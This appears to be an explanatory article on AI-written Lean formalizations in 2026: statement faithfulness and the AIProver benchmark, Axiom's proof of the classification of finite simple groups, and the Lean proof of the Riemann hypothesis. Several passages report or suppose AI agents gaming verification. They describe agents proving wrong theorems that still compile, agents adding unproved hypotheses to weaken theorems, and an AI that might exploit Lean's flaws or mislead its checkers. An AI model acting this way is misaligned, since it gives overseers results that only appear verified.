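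In December, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which affects how calculus works on them. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, whereas the papers also conclude that there are infinitely many. The Lean check therefore covers the disproof but not the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

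### How often translations are faithful

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, measured faithfulness on 771 theorems with proofs. They took the theorems from a textbook on logic and from the library of the proof assistant Mizar, choosing those with the longest Mizar proofs. None had a public Lean version for an AI system to copy. They ask four things of a translation:

- Lean accepts the code.
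- The proof is complete, with no `sorry`.
- The formal theorem has the same content as the original, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions.
- The formal proof follows the strategy of the original proof.

Lean checks the first two, and a judge has to decide the others. The published rates measure "semantic correctness", which concerns the theorem and not the route of the proof. Jana and colleagues say no reliable check exists for whether two proofs follow the same route, because existing methods rely on AI judges that are slow and inconsistent.

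AIProver combines a language model with software for running it as an agent. It works alone or as an add-on to general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each system had four attempts at each theorem and needed to succeed only once.

| System | Theorems with a faithful translation |
|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5, the model that AIProver started from | 15.7% |
| Aristotle | 18.4% |
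| OpenGauss | 21.5% |
| Codex | 34.1% |
| AIProver | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 79.8% |

AIProver's advantage over other systems may be smaller on other tests, because the same team designed this test and trained AIProver on related material. Even the best combination failed on one theorem in five. If a user receives four translations and only one is faithful, they still have to work out which one.

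If an agent is scored only on whether its code compiles, it gains as much from proving the wrong theorem as from proving the right one. AIProver's training addressed this by giving 0.50 points out of 1 for a faithful statement with an unfinished proof, and 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong theorem.

Jana and colleagues also cite ShadowBench, a test with 178 research-level examples. The best agent wrote statements that compiled for 61.8% of the examples but had the right meaning for only 11.2%, so fewer than one in five of the statements that compiled were faithful.

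*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined whether the judges were too strict by having human reviewers blindly grade translations from eight systems. For seven of the eight, most of the gap between the rate of compiling and the rate of being judged faithful came from real translation errors.

### Ways to audit a statement

The most reliable remedy is to use a statement that experts have already examined. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* is a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, and its maintainers ask people to report and correct errors in the statements. The benchmark *Lean Eval* has its authors write each trusted statement once, and the comparator checks every submission against it. Trusted statements still need maintenance. *Lean Eval* confirms that each statement compiles in both versions of Lean it supports, but it doesn't check that an updated definition still has the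 same meaning.

When no trusted statement exists, two people or AI systems can each write one independently, then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Bhavik Mehta did this for Trinity's definitions in 2025. If the proof fails, at least one version may be wrong. Even if it succeeds, both could contain the same mistake, especially if the same AI model wrote them.

Testing a statement on known cases takes less work. A reader of Buzzard's two lines could put in zero, and someone given a new definition of "even" could try 7. The Liquid Tensor Experiment tested its definitions in a similar way. If a definition depends on something existing, such as the smallest n with some property, the test should include a proof that the thing exists. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a stricter rule that forbids definitions from introducing junk values. A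 person must also approve each match between a formal statement and the original, and the project records the approval. Scott Armstrong's workflow guards against weakened theorems by requiring every hypothesis to come from the text, be needed to set up the types, or be a correction that the author has approved.

These checks take less time if the user knows where to look. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library for research in economics and computation, puts the statements that correspond to a paper into one short file, separate from the proofs. The user compares this file with the paper, and any corrections go into the instructions for future agents.

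AI judges can help people decide which translations to read first. *FaithSieve* (2026) rates each translation overall, and rates its premises and conclusion separately, all from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the overall rating by the square root of the product of the other two. A translation with perfect premises and a conclusion rated 0 therefore scores 0, while a simple average could give it a fairly high score. But an AI system also produces these ratings, and given Meta's experience with AI judges, people still need to read the statements that score highly.

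### Asking the author

If a sentence has two reasonable meanings, comparing the formal statement with the text won't show which one is right. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes an AI system that first turns the paper into a dependency graph and reviews each statement for faithfulness, ambiguity and correctness. If the context makes an ambiguous statement's meaning clear, the system records it as an explicit clarification, which the author can change. Otherwise it stops and asks the author in ordinary mathematical language. It then formalizes the statements and proofs, and links each piece of Lean code to the passage it came from.

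The developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, five of the seven results needed revision, and in another, 15 of the 29 did. In the first paper, the system also made 94 intended meanings explicit. The authors had to answer a few further questions, such as whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size. Checking a proof in Lean cannot settle such a question, because both readings may give valid theorems.

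The paper with seven results is about measuring the effect of a treatment when some unobserved shock is extreme. The system found a counterexample showing that one of the paper's main formulas was wrong under the printed assumptions. In the counterexample, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, and W is the size of a person's shock. In the treated group, the treatment raises a person's outcome by W. In the untreated group, it would have raised it by T(W), where T swaps large values for small ones without changing the overall distribution. The effects therefore have the same distribution in both groups, as the paper assumed. But when the shock is extreme, the treatment has a huge effect on people in the treated group and would have had very little on the others. The formula uses data from the treated group and gives 3/2, while the true average, suitably scaled, is 3/4.

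The authors kept the formula and added the missing conditions. The main condition is that treated and untreated people with the same characteristics and the same shock would respond alike on average. Lean then accepted all seven revised results. The formal theorem deliberately differs from the one in the original paper, and the authors changed the paper to match. If a system had repaired the theorem without reporting the change, the false version would have remained in print.

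Three papers chosen by the developers are not enough to show how often other papers need such repairs. The method also depends on an author who knows what the paper was supposed to mean. OpenAI's October papers came from an AI model, so there is no human author to ask. For the main theorems, mathematicians can often check the literature, since a conjecture open since 1960 has a published statement. The new definitions and lemmas inside the proofs have no earlier version to compare with, so anyone who wants to build on them will have to decide what they should mean.

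## The classification of finite simple groups and the Stacks Project, October to November 2026

About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Nobody could check all of it. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math, which had formalized the prime gap theorem in August, published a complete Lean proof. The company's agents had found many mistakes in the published arguments, and one mistake forced it to look for a new proof of an important step.

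### The list of simple groups

The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Some groups contain a normal subgroup, a smaller group that one can divide out to leave a simpler one. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the one whose only operation is doing nothing. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes, although the same simple groups can sometimes combine to form different groups.

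The classification is a complete list of these pieces, which Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) compares to a periodic table:

- cyclic groups of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- alternating groups, which contain half of the ways to rearrange five or more objects (those that take an even number of swaps)
- 16 infinite families of groups "of Lie type", constructed over finite number systems
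- 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no family

The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980 using an algebra with 196,884 dimensions.

Testa's lecture slides, *CFSG* (2026), outline how to prove by contradiction that the list is complete. Mathematicians suppose that some finite simple groups are missing and take the smallest. Any smaller group inside it must then break down into known pieces. By the odd-order theorem, the missing group has an even number of elements, so it contains an involution, an operation that cancels itself when done twice. The operations that can be done before or after the involution with the same result form a smaller group called its centralizer. Mathematicians use the centralizer, whose pieces are all known, to work out what the whole group must be,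 and in each of a great many cases they find that it was on the list after all.

### Why people worried about the proof

In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for classifying the finite simple groups, and in 1983 he announced that the classification was complete. But one class, the quasithin groups, still lacked a full proof. Mathematicians cited the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof.

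Nobody could be sure this was the last one. The articles cite each other across several decades, and their authors often left out conditions that seemed obvious at the time. A reader could find every article reasonable and still miss a place where two of them don't fit together. Aschbacher thought it impossible to write such a long argument without making mistakes, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a sensational Chinese account of Axiom's project.

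The few people who knew the proof well were also getting older. Some of them had been writing a more orderly version, the "second-generation" proof, but had finished only part of it when Thomas reported on the effort in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015).

### Twenty-four days in October

A team based at Tsinghua University in Beijing had already formalized part of the proof. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that between January and August the team's AI system produced 994,000 lines of Lean from 1,037 pages of books and papers. The code proves four major theorems used in the classification, including the odd-order theorem. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, thought they were still very far from formalizing the full classification.

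Axiom did that in less than a month. The fullest account is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. People at Axiom first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of agents began claiming tasks on 2 October. On 10 October, a message in the team's chat channel read "WE PROVED MONSTER IS SIMPLE." Three days later, the agents wrote code all day but finished only one task. The remaining tasks contained too many unsolved problems, so Axiom split them up and made the agents explain how the smaller proofs would together prove the intended theorem.

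Early in the project, agents often weakened theorems by adding hypotheses that nobody had proved, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. The finished proof cannot contain a hidden hypothesis of this kind, because an unproved hypothesis has to be carried forward until it appears in the final theorem.

The proof has 43.1 million lines, about 17 times as many as Mathlib, and 2.05 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). It contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms. The agents' first plan drew on 139 papers and books, but *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports 715 for the whole project. Bhavik Mehta was one of the project's four core contributors.

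### Errors in the literature

The agents logged hundreds of anomalies. Axiom describes most as minor: typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. It counts 34 as noteworthy departures from the published record.

One of these was in the work that had closed the gap in 2004. Aschbacher and Smith had stated in a lemma that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a counterexample, the group SL₂(5), for which one quantity is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

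The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. For a group G, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines G as unbalanced if it has an involution t, with centralizer C(t), for which O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

The group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects is an example of an unbalanced group. Let t be the operation that swaps the first two objects. A rearrangement commutes with t exactly when it keeps those two in the first two places, in either order, so C(t) has 2 × 6 = 12 elements. Three of them, including the one that does nothing, rotate the last three objects and form a normal subgroup of C(t). The full group is unbalanced because its only normal subgroup of odd size is the trivial one, which does not contain these three rotations.

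The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, which lets mathematicians deduce what an unknown group might be from something they see in one of its centralizers.

Walter's proof concerned a particular family of simple groups. Walter considered an involution acting on a member of the family and examined the simple groups that appear in the involution's centralizer, assuming that these groups also belonged to the family.

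The agents found that this fails for a group called PSL₂(49). For a suitable number q, PSL₂(q) consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 and entries from a number system with q elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. The system with 49 elements contains the one with 7. Just as complex conjugation fixes exactly the real numbers, raising to the seventh power fixes exactly the seven numbers in the smaller system, and doing either operation twice returns every number to its original value. Raising each matrix entry to the seventh power is therefore an involution acting on PSL₂(49), and PSL₂(7) appears in its centralizer. But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7), because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

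### The repair

The counterexample did not refute the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but Axiom needed another way to prove it. Axiom could have used the second-generation proof, but that would have added many new prerequisites. It instead consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. A theory of "maximal 2-components" that Solomon had published in 1976 suggested a way around the faulty step.

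The agents then constructed and formalized a new result called "Preservation of simple tops". It gives conditions under which a simple group found in one subgroup is still present when mathematicians compare that subgroup with certain others. This result, together with some known ones, let the agents prove the theorem in the form the classification needs. Axiom published the argument in a 35-page paper.

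虎嗅网 exaggerates in calling this the first time that AI had been a research partner, and more than a checker, at the highest level of pure mathematics. AI systems had already been solving famous open problems for months. The agents found the error and proved the new result, but the idea for the route came from people. According to 机器之心, after the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof by first-generation methods, and it doesn't need the new result.

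### How reliable was the old proof?

None of the 34 noteworthy problems made the classification false. Across 15,000 pages, they average about one every 440 pages. The real rate may be higher, because the agents had no reason to look for errors in arguments they didn't use, and Axiom decided which problems were noteworthy.

Group theorists were therefore right to trust the theorem, but they had less reason to trust any particular page of the proof. Anyone who had used Walter's assumption, or the lemma with the wrong equals sign, in other work would have been relying on a false statement. Axiom says it will publish its full list of errors in consultation with several of the experts, and the list may be more useful to group theorists than the 43 million lines.

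The classification is a favourable case, however, because hundreds of people had used it for decades and would probably have noticed if it had led to absurd results. Most published theorems get far less use, so we can't infer from the good result here how many of them are true.

### 5,600 lines of definitions

The final theorem states that every finite simple group is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) one of the groups on a list. To know what Lean has checked, a reader must know which groups the code puts on that list. Kevin Buzzard traced the relevant definitions on Xena in mid-November. The theorem is stated in a file in Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written mathematics, and that file imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions needed to understand the statement, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which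 are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He added that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake, although a proof is normally worth little until someone knows that the statement is right. Suppose the code for one of the sporadic groups had a wrong number in it and defined some other group instead. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and Lean would have no valid proof to accept.

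The same reasoning shows that the 26 sporadic entries on the list are all real sporadic groups, provided that each entry specifies exactly one group. The 26 real sporadic groups must all appear somewhere on the list, so if none of them is in an infinite family, they fill all 26 entries.

The proof is weaker evidence that the infinite families are defined correctly, because a definition could include too many groups. Every finite group has the same structure as some group of matrices over a finite number system, so if a careless definition of one Lie-type family had included all groups of matrices, the theorem would be true but worthless. Such an error is unlikely here, since it would have allowed a very short proof, which agents looking for easy ways out would probably have found within a day. A definition that wrongly included only a few groups that are not simple would have made no noticeable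 difference to the proof.

Readers can deal with this by proving the other direction, that every group on the list is finite and simple. When members of the Lean community discussed the classification in November 2024, Johan Commelin suggested this as a good warm-up for the hard part. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, September 2026) gives separate constructions of 15 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Someone could now try to prove in Lean that Höhn's groups match Tau Ceti's, much as Mehta compared two sets of definitions for Trinity. That would not cover the other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, or the other ten families.

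People could also read the definitions. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read all 5,600 lines in 56 hours. That is a small job compared with the original proof, which took about 100 mathematicians decades, and it is odd that nobody seems to have done it in the first few weeks. 机器之心 notes that Axiom's repository lists the review status as the team's own assessment.

### The dispute over reuse

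Ten days before Axiom's announcement, seven prominent Lean experts, including Buzzard and Commelin, published a warning about code of this kind in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends Avigad's complaint about the sphere-packing proof to mass formalization, arguing that formalizing a theorem nobody doubted is worth little unless people use the code afterwards.

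Avigad and colleagues report that Sidharth Hariharan's team eventually threw away Gauss's code for dimension 8 because cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth. The team went back to writing its own version, with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also think that Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have "little ongoing value". Buzzard signed this judgement too, although he had praised the achievement warmly in September.

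The problem is partly one of style. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, explains that usable code is made of small, carefully chosen lemmas, which keep later proofs short. Translating a written argument directly tends to produce "walls of haves", long runs of facts introduced with Lean's keyword `have`. Lean accepts these, but each fact is local to one proof, so other proofs cannot cite it. Asher points out that the Fermat code's reliance on special cases also makes it harder to reuse.

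Axiom's next release, on 4 November, was a formalization of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005 and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* contrasts this library, which consists of thousands of definitions and lemmas for others to import, with the classification, which is organized around one theorem. The Stacks Project gives each of its results a permanent four-character tag, and Axiom attached these tags to the Lean declarations. Readers can therefore go from any declaration to the text it is supposed to translate, which makes the definitions much easier to check.

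The two projects used similar amounts of code per page:

| Project | Source pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 | 43.1 million | about 2,900 |
| Stacks Project | about 7,500 | 16 million | about 2,100 |
| Tsinghua's four theorems | 1,037 | 994,000 | about 960 |

The classification needed about a third more lines per page than the Stacks Project. A difference in this direction is unsurprising, because the Stacks Project spells out its assumptions and gives the tags of the results used at each step, while research articles leave much of this to the reader. The page count for the classification also leaves out background books that the agents had to formalize, so the true number of lines per page is probably lower. The Tsinghua team used less than half as many lines per page as either Axiom project. Its sources covered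 only part of the classification, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the length of Axiom's code comes from how its agents write.

Other people have to build on a library to show that it is useful; a low ratio and tags aren't enough. By early December the Stacks library had been available for only a month, but the classification already offers one good example of reuse. About 1.2 million of Axiom's lines came from Qiuzhen-CFSG, which is presumably a later version of the Tsinghua team's code, since several of the team's members study at Tsinghua's Qiuzhen College. If so, agents at one organization took a large body of AI-written Lean from another and built a much bigger proof on it. Testa, who wrote the advice about small lemmas, belongs to the Tsinghua team, so this code may have been better than most.

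### Where to put machine-written mathematics

Mathlib has few reviewers and high standards, so other libraries have begun to take what it can't. They differ mainly in how much they demand:

- merely-true accepts almost anything that Lean has checked. According to thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the idea came from Commelin and Kim Morrison, and the library ignores duplication, generality and documentation.
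- Lean Pool is stricter. It holds 129 projects with about 900,000 lines, and relies on automatic style checks and AI judgement instead of human review.
- Tau Ceti aims for a single coherent library of reusable results at the highest quality that AI contributors can achieve.

Commelin and Morrison also signed the October warning. Storing rough code separately doesn't contradict that warning, because it keeps the code away from Mathlib's reviewers and doesn't imply that anyone will find it useful.

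Tau Ceti is the more ambitious attempt to answer the critics. It follows their view that a library needs general definitions and a human plan, but it does not require people to write or review the code. The classification theorem gives the library a prominent use, but also shows that a library with a human-written roadmap and thorough AI reviews can still contain 5,600 important lines that no person is known to have read.

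### One library for all of mathematics?

Jared Duker Lichtman, the mathematician who wrote much of the plan for Gauss's proof of the strong prime number theorem, has proposed a much larger project, the Mathematics Autoformalization Project. It would formalize all known mathematics in about 10 billion lines of Lean. He compares it to the Human Genome Project and wants universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments to coordinate the work. The library would be public and define each concept once.

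Asher, who supports the proposal, argues that the present approach wastes effort because every large project builds its own foundations. One of his examples is the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found the disproof in May. The argument is short but uses class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete one took 1.2 million. Under Lichtman's plan, somebody would write the other million or so lines once and everybody could use them.

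Ten billion lines may be too low an estimate. At Axiom's ratios, they would cover between 3.5 and 4.7 million pages, or roughly one page for each of the several million papers mathematicians have published. A library of that size would have to be far more compact than Axiom's code or leave out most of the literature. Sharing one library would avoid a lot of repetition, but nobody knows how much.

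Checking the library would also be a problem. Asher reports that the Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine. Ten billion lines at the same speed would take nearly six months.

Avigad and colleagues share the goal. They imagine mathematicians and AI systems working together on new research while Lean rejects wrong steps, and they think this will require a comprehensive, high-quality library. But they object to formalizing everything as fast as possible. They write that a library nobody uses would at best waste millions of dollars, and they fear it would also discourage people from doing the job properly. They consider a bad formalization of known results worse than none.

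Henry Cohn, whose method with Noam Elkies is the basis of the sphere-packing proofs, raised a more general worry in September. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argued that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need to ask. If he is right, a huge library of correct theorems would be of limited use to people who didn't understand its contents. Lichtman's plan partly answers this objection by linking each formal statement to the ordinary mathematics it represents.

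The disagreement is largely about whether a poor library can be improved later. The sphere-packing case supports Avigad and colleagues about the code, since even experts with AI tools found it easier to start again than to repair what Gauss had written. But it also suggests that the damage need not be permanent, because Hariharan's team is still working on its own version after losing the chance to be first and spending months on code that it then discarded.

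## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof without a readable account, November 2026

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups had published proofs to follow, and mathematicians already accepted both theorems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before. He had worked it out with Claude. He published 17 million lines of code and a four-page note, but no paper that experts could read for the argument, so the code was the only good evidence that he had proved anything.

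### The hypothesis

The zeta function, which played the main part in the strong prime number theorem, is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½, so that they lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The page of checks published by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, includes Mathlib's definition, which is equivalent to this one:

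```lean
def RiemannClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes s = 1 because zeta is undefined there and Lean assigns it a placeholder value.

The position of the zeros limits how irregular the primes can be. If none has a real part above ½, the error |ψ(x) − x| is at most a constant times √x · (log x)². For x = 10^100 and a constant of 1, that is about one part in 2 × 10^45, compared with one part in four million under the strong prime number theorem. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the number of primes up to n is about what one would get if each whole number x had an independent 1/log x chance of being prime, apart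 from the usual random error of roughly √n. OpenAI's October paper had already ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8, and Aaronson thinks that result was enough for most of the consequences for number theory.

### What Alpöge released

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the release has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, about seven times the length of Mathlib. It has almost no comments. Alpöge's note described a written version as more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to publish. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

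Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but Alpöge guided Claude for months. He wanted to imitate the method Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 1)³ vanishes three times at 1. A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m, so a high multiplicity relative to the degree gives a tight limit on the number of points.

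Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form (a generalization of a modular form) into another one with a different group of symmetries. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages:

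1. Chains of about √x theta lifts, with other tools, give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. For any small ε, the sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), and Y can be as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part σ greater than ½ would add a wave to these sums, with a height that grows like x^σ. For small enough ε the wave would break through the limit, so there is no such zero.
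3. The non-trivial zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part ½. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Analytic number theorists know the last two stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the upper limit. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that on a first look the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms. Mathlib lacked much of that theory. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code and the rest builds the tools for it.

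One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean formalization was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena what people should ask about Lean code written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists his questions:

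1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities satisfactorily answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

The statement was the easy part to check, because experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. A number theorist who can read Lean can check it in minutes. The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, needed 5,600 lines of definitions that no person is known to have read.

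Compiling the code required a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer had run out of memory on the shorter Fermat proof, and he refused to make any claim about that proof until Anthropic lent him a bigger computer. The Riemann code took 21 hours to compile on one large cloud server, according to Jay. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones, since a doctored copy of Mathlib could have defined the zeta function differently. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

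To check whether the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, the comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file.

Kernel bugs were the most serious worry after the summer's false proofs, so the volunteers ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof. Sutherland reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one type that it uses, but the current version of con-leche accepted it. By 22 November con-ron and lean4lean had accepted it too. Con-leche and con-ron matter most because their checking algorithm comes with a proof of consistency.

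The joint statement slightly overstated the checking by listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, that run still had no result on the morning of 22 November. By then the official kernel had rechecked every compiled file separately, and nothing had rejected any part of the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, again written with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the comparator passed this proof the next day after five hours, with all six of its kernels in agreement, so the theorem no longer depends on the original 17 million lines.

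Another weakness was that some of the checking depended on Claude, which more runs of the same programs would not fix. Claude wrote both Lean proofs and con-leche. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran their checks with Claude Code. If Claude had deliberately misled people or made the same mistake everywhere, these checks would have been poor evidence. But people wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and the dozens of volunteers did not all rely on one AI model to report their computers' output.

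### What the certificate covers

The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble zeta, except that each term 1/n^s has a coefficient that depends only on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number. Mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, just as they use zeta to study primes as a whole. The generalized hypothesis is that any zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½.

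Machines checked the proof of the generalized hypothesis as thoroughly as the proof of the original. The checkers went through the entire release, and con-leche matched all five of its main theorems against the file that imports only Mathlib. People have scrutinized the formal statement less, because it comes from the release itself and lacks the years of use and review behind Mathlib's definition of the original hypothesis. It is short enough to read, though, and Rubinstein has published an explanation of why it has the right meaning.

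Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions that Alpöge's theorems do not cover, including the Dedekind zeta functions, which describe primes in number systems bigger than the whole numbers. Some older results were proved only on the assumption that the generalized hypothesis is true. Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number is prime needs that assumption only for Dirichlet L-functions, so the result now holds without it. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Artin's conjecture needs it for Dedekind zeta functions, so the Lean proof does not complete his argument. One case of Artin's conjecture is that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal for 1/p takes p − 1 digits to repeat, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does.

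### The written account in early December

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both written with the help of AI systems. He wanted an account in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves using published theorems, and a main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright.

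Sernau's group published two editions of its Lean proof. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines, with explanations for human readers. The large reduction came from rewriting the argument. Volunteers had earlier tried to shorten the original by deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled.

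Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes that the original corresponded to 250,000 pages. With Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000, the same method gives about 310. That is probably too low, because Rubinstein's guide is already nearly that long and still has 13 gaps, and because compact code contains more mathematics per line than the original.

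Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist talk about the proof. The next day, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Both Rubinstein and Holtz explain how the hypothesis follows from a hard arithmetic bound, but they rely on the Lean proof for the bound itself.

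### Is this better than refereeing?

Almost all claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis have been wrong, so an ordinary referee's approval is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that one claim in 1,000 is right, and that a referee accepts every right proof and one wrong proof in ten. Out of 1,000 claims, the referee would accept the right one and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted claim would have only a 1% chance of being right. If a set of proof checkers accepted just one wrong proof in a million, an accepted claim would have about a 99.9% chance. These rates are invented, and one in a million would be far too low if somebody had searched for a proof that fooled the checkers. But a lower error rate is why mathematicians could believe a Lean proof of the hypothesis when they would have ignored a favourable review.

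On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft came out a year earlier than planned. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had written to Vakil with problems that AI models had found in the draft. The problems may be repairable. The comparison still favours Lean, because a day of machine checking settled whether a much longer proof was right, and months of expert reading had not settled that for the draft.

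Aaronson bet that Alpöge's proof would stand, though he was not completely sure. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, but he saw no sign of it here. He pointed out that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. That record is short, and a bad formal proof may take longer to expose than a sign error in a paper, but it is what one would expect if the checks work. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

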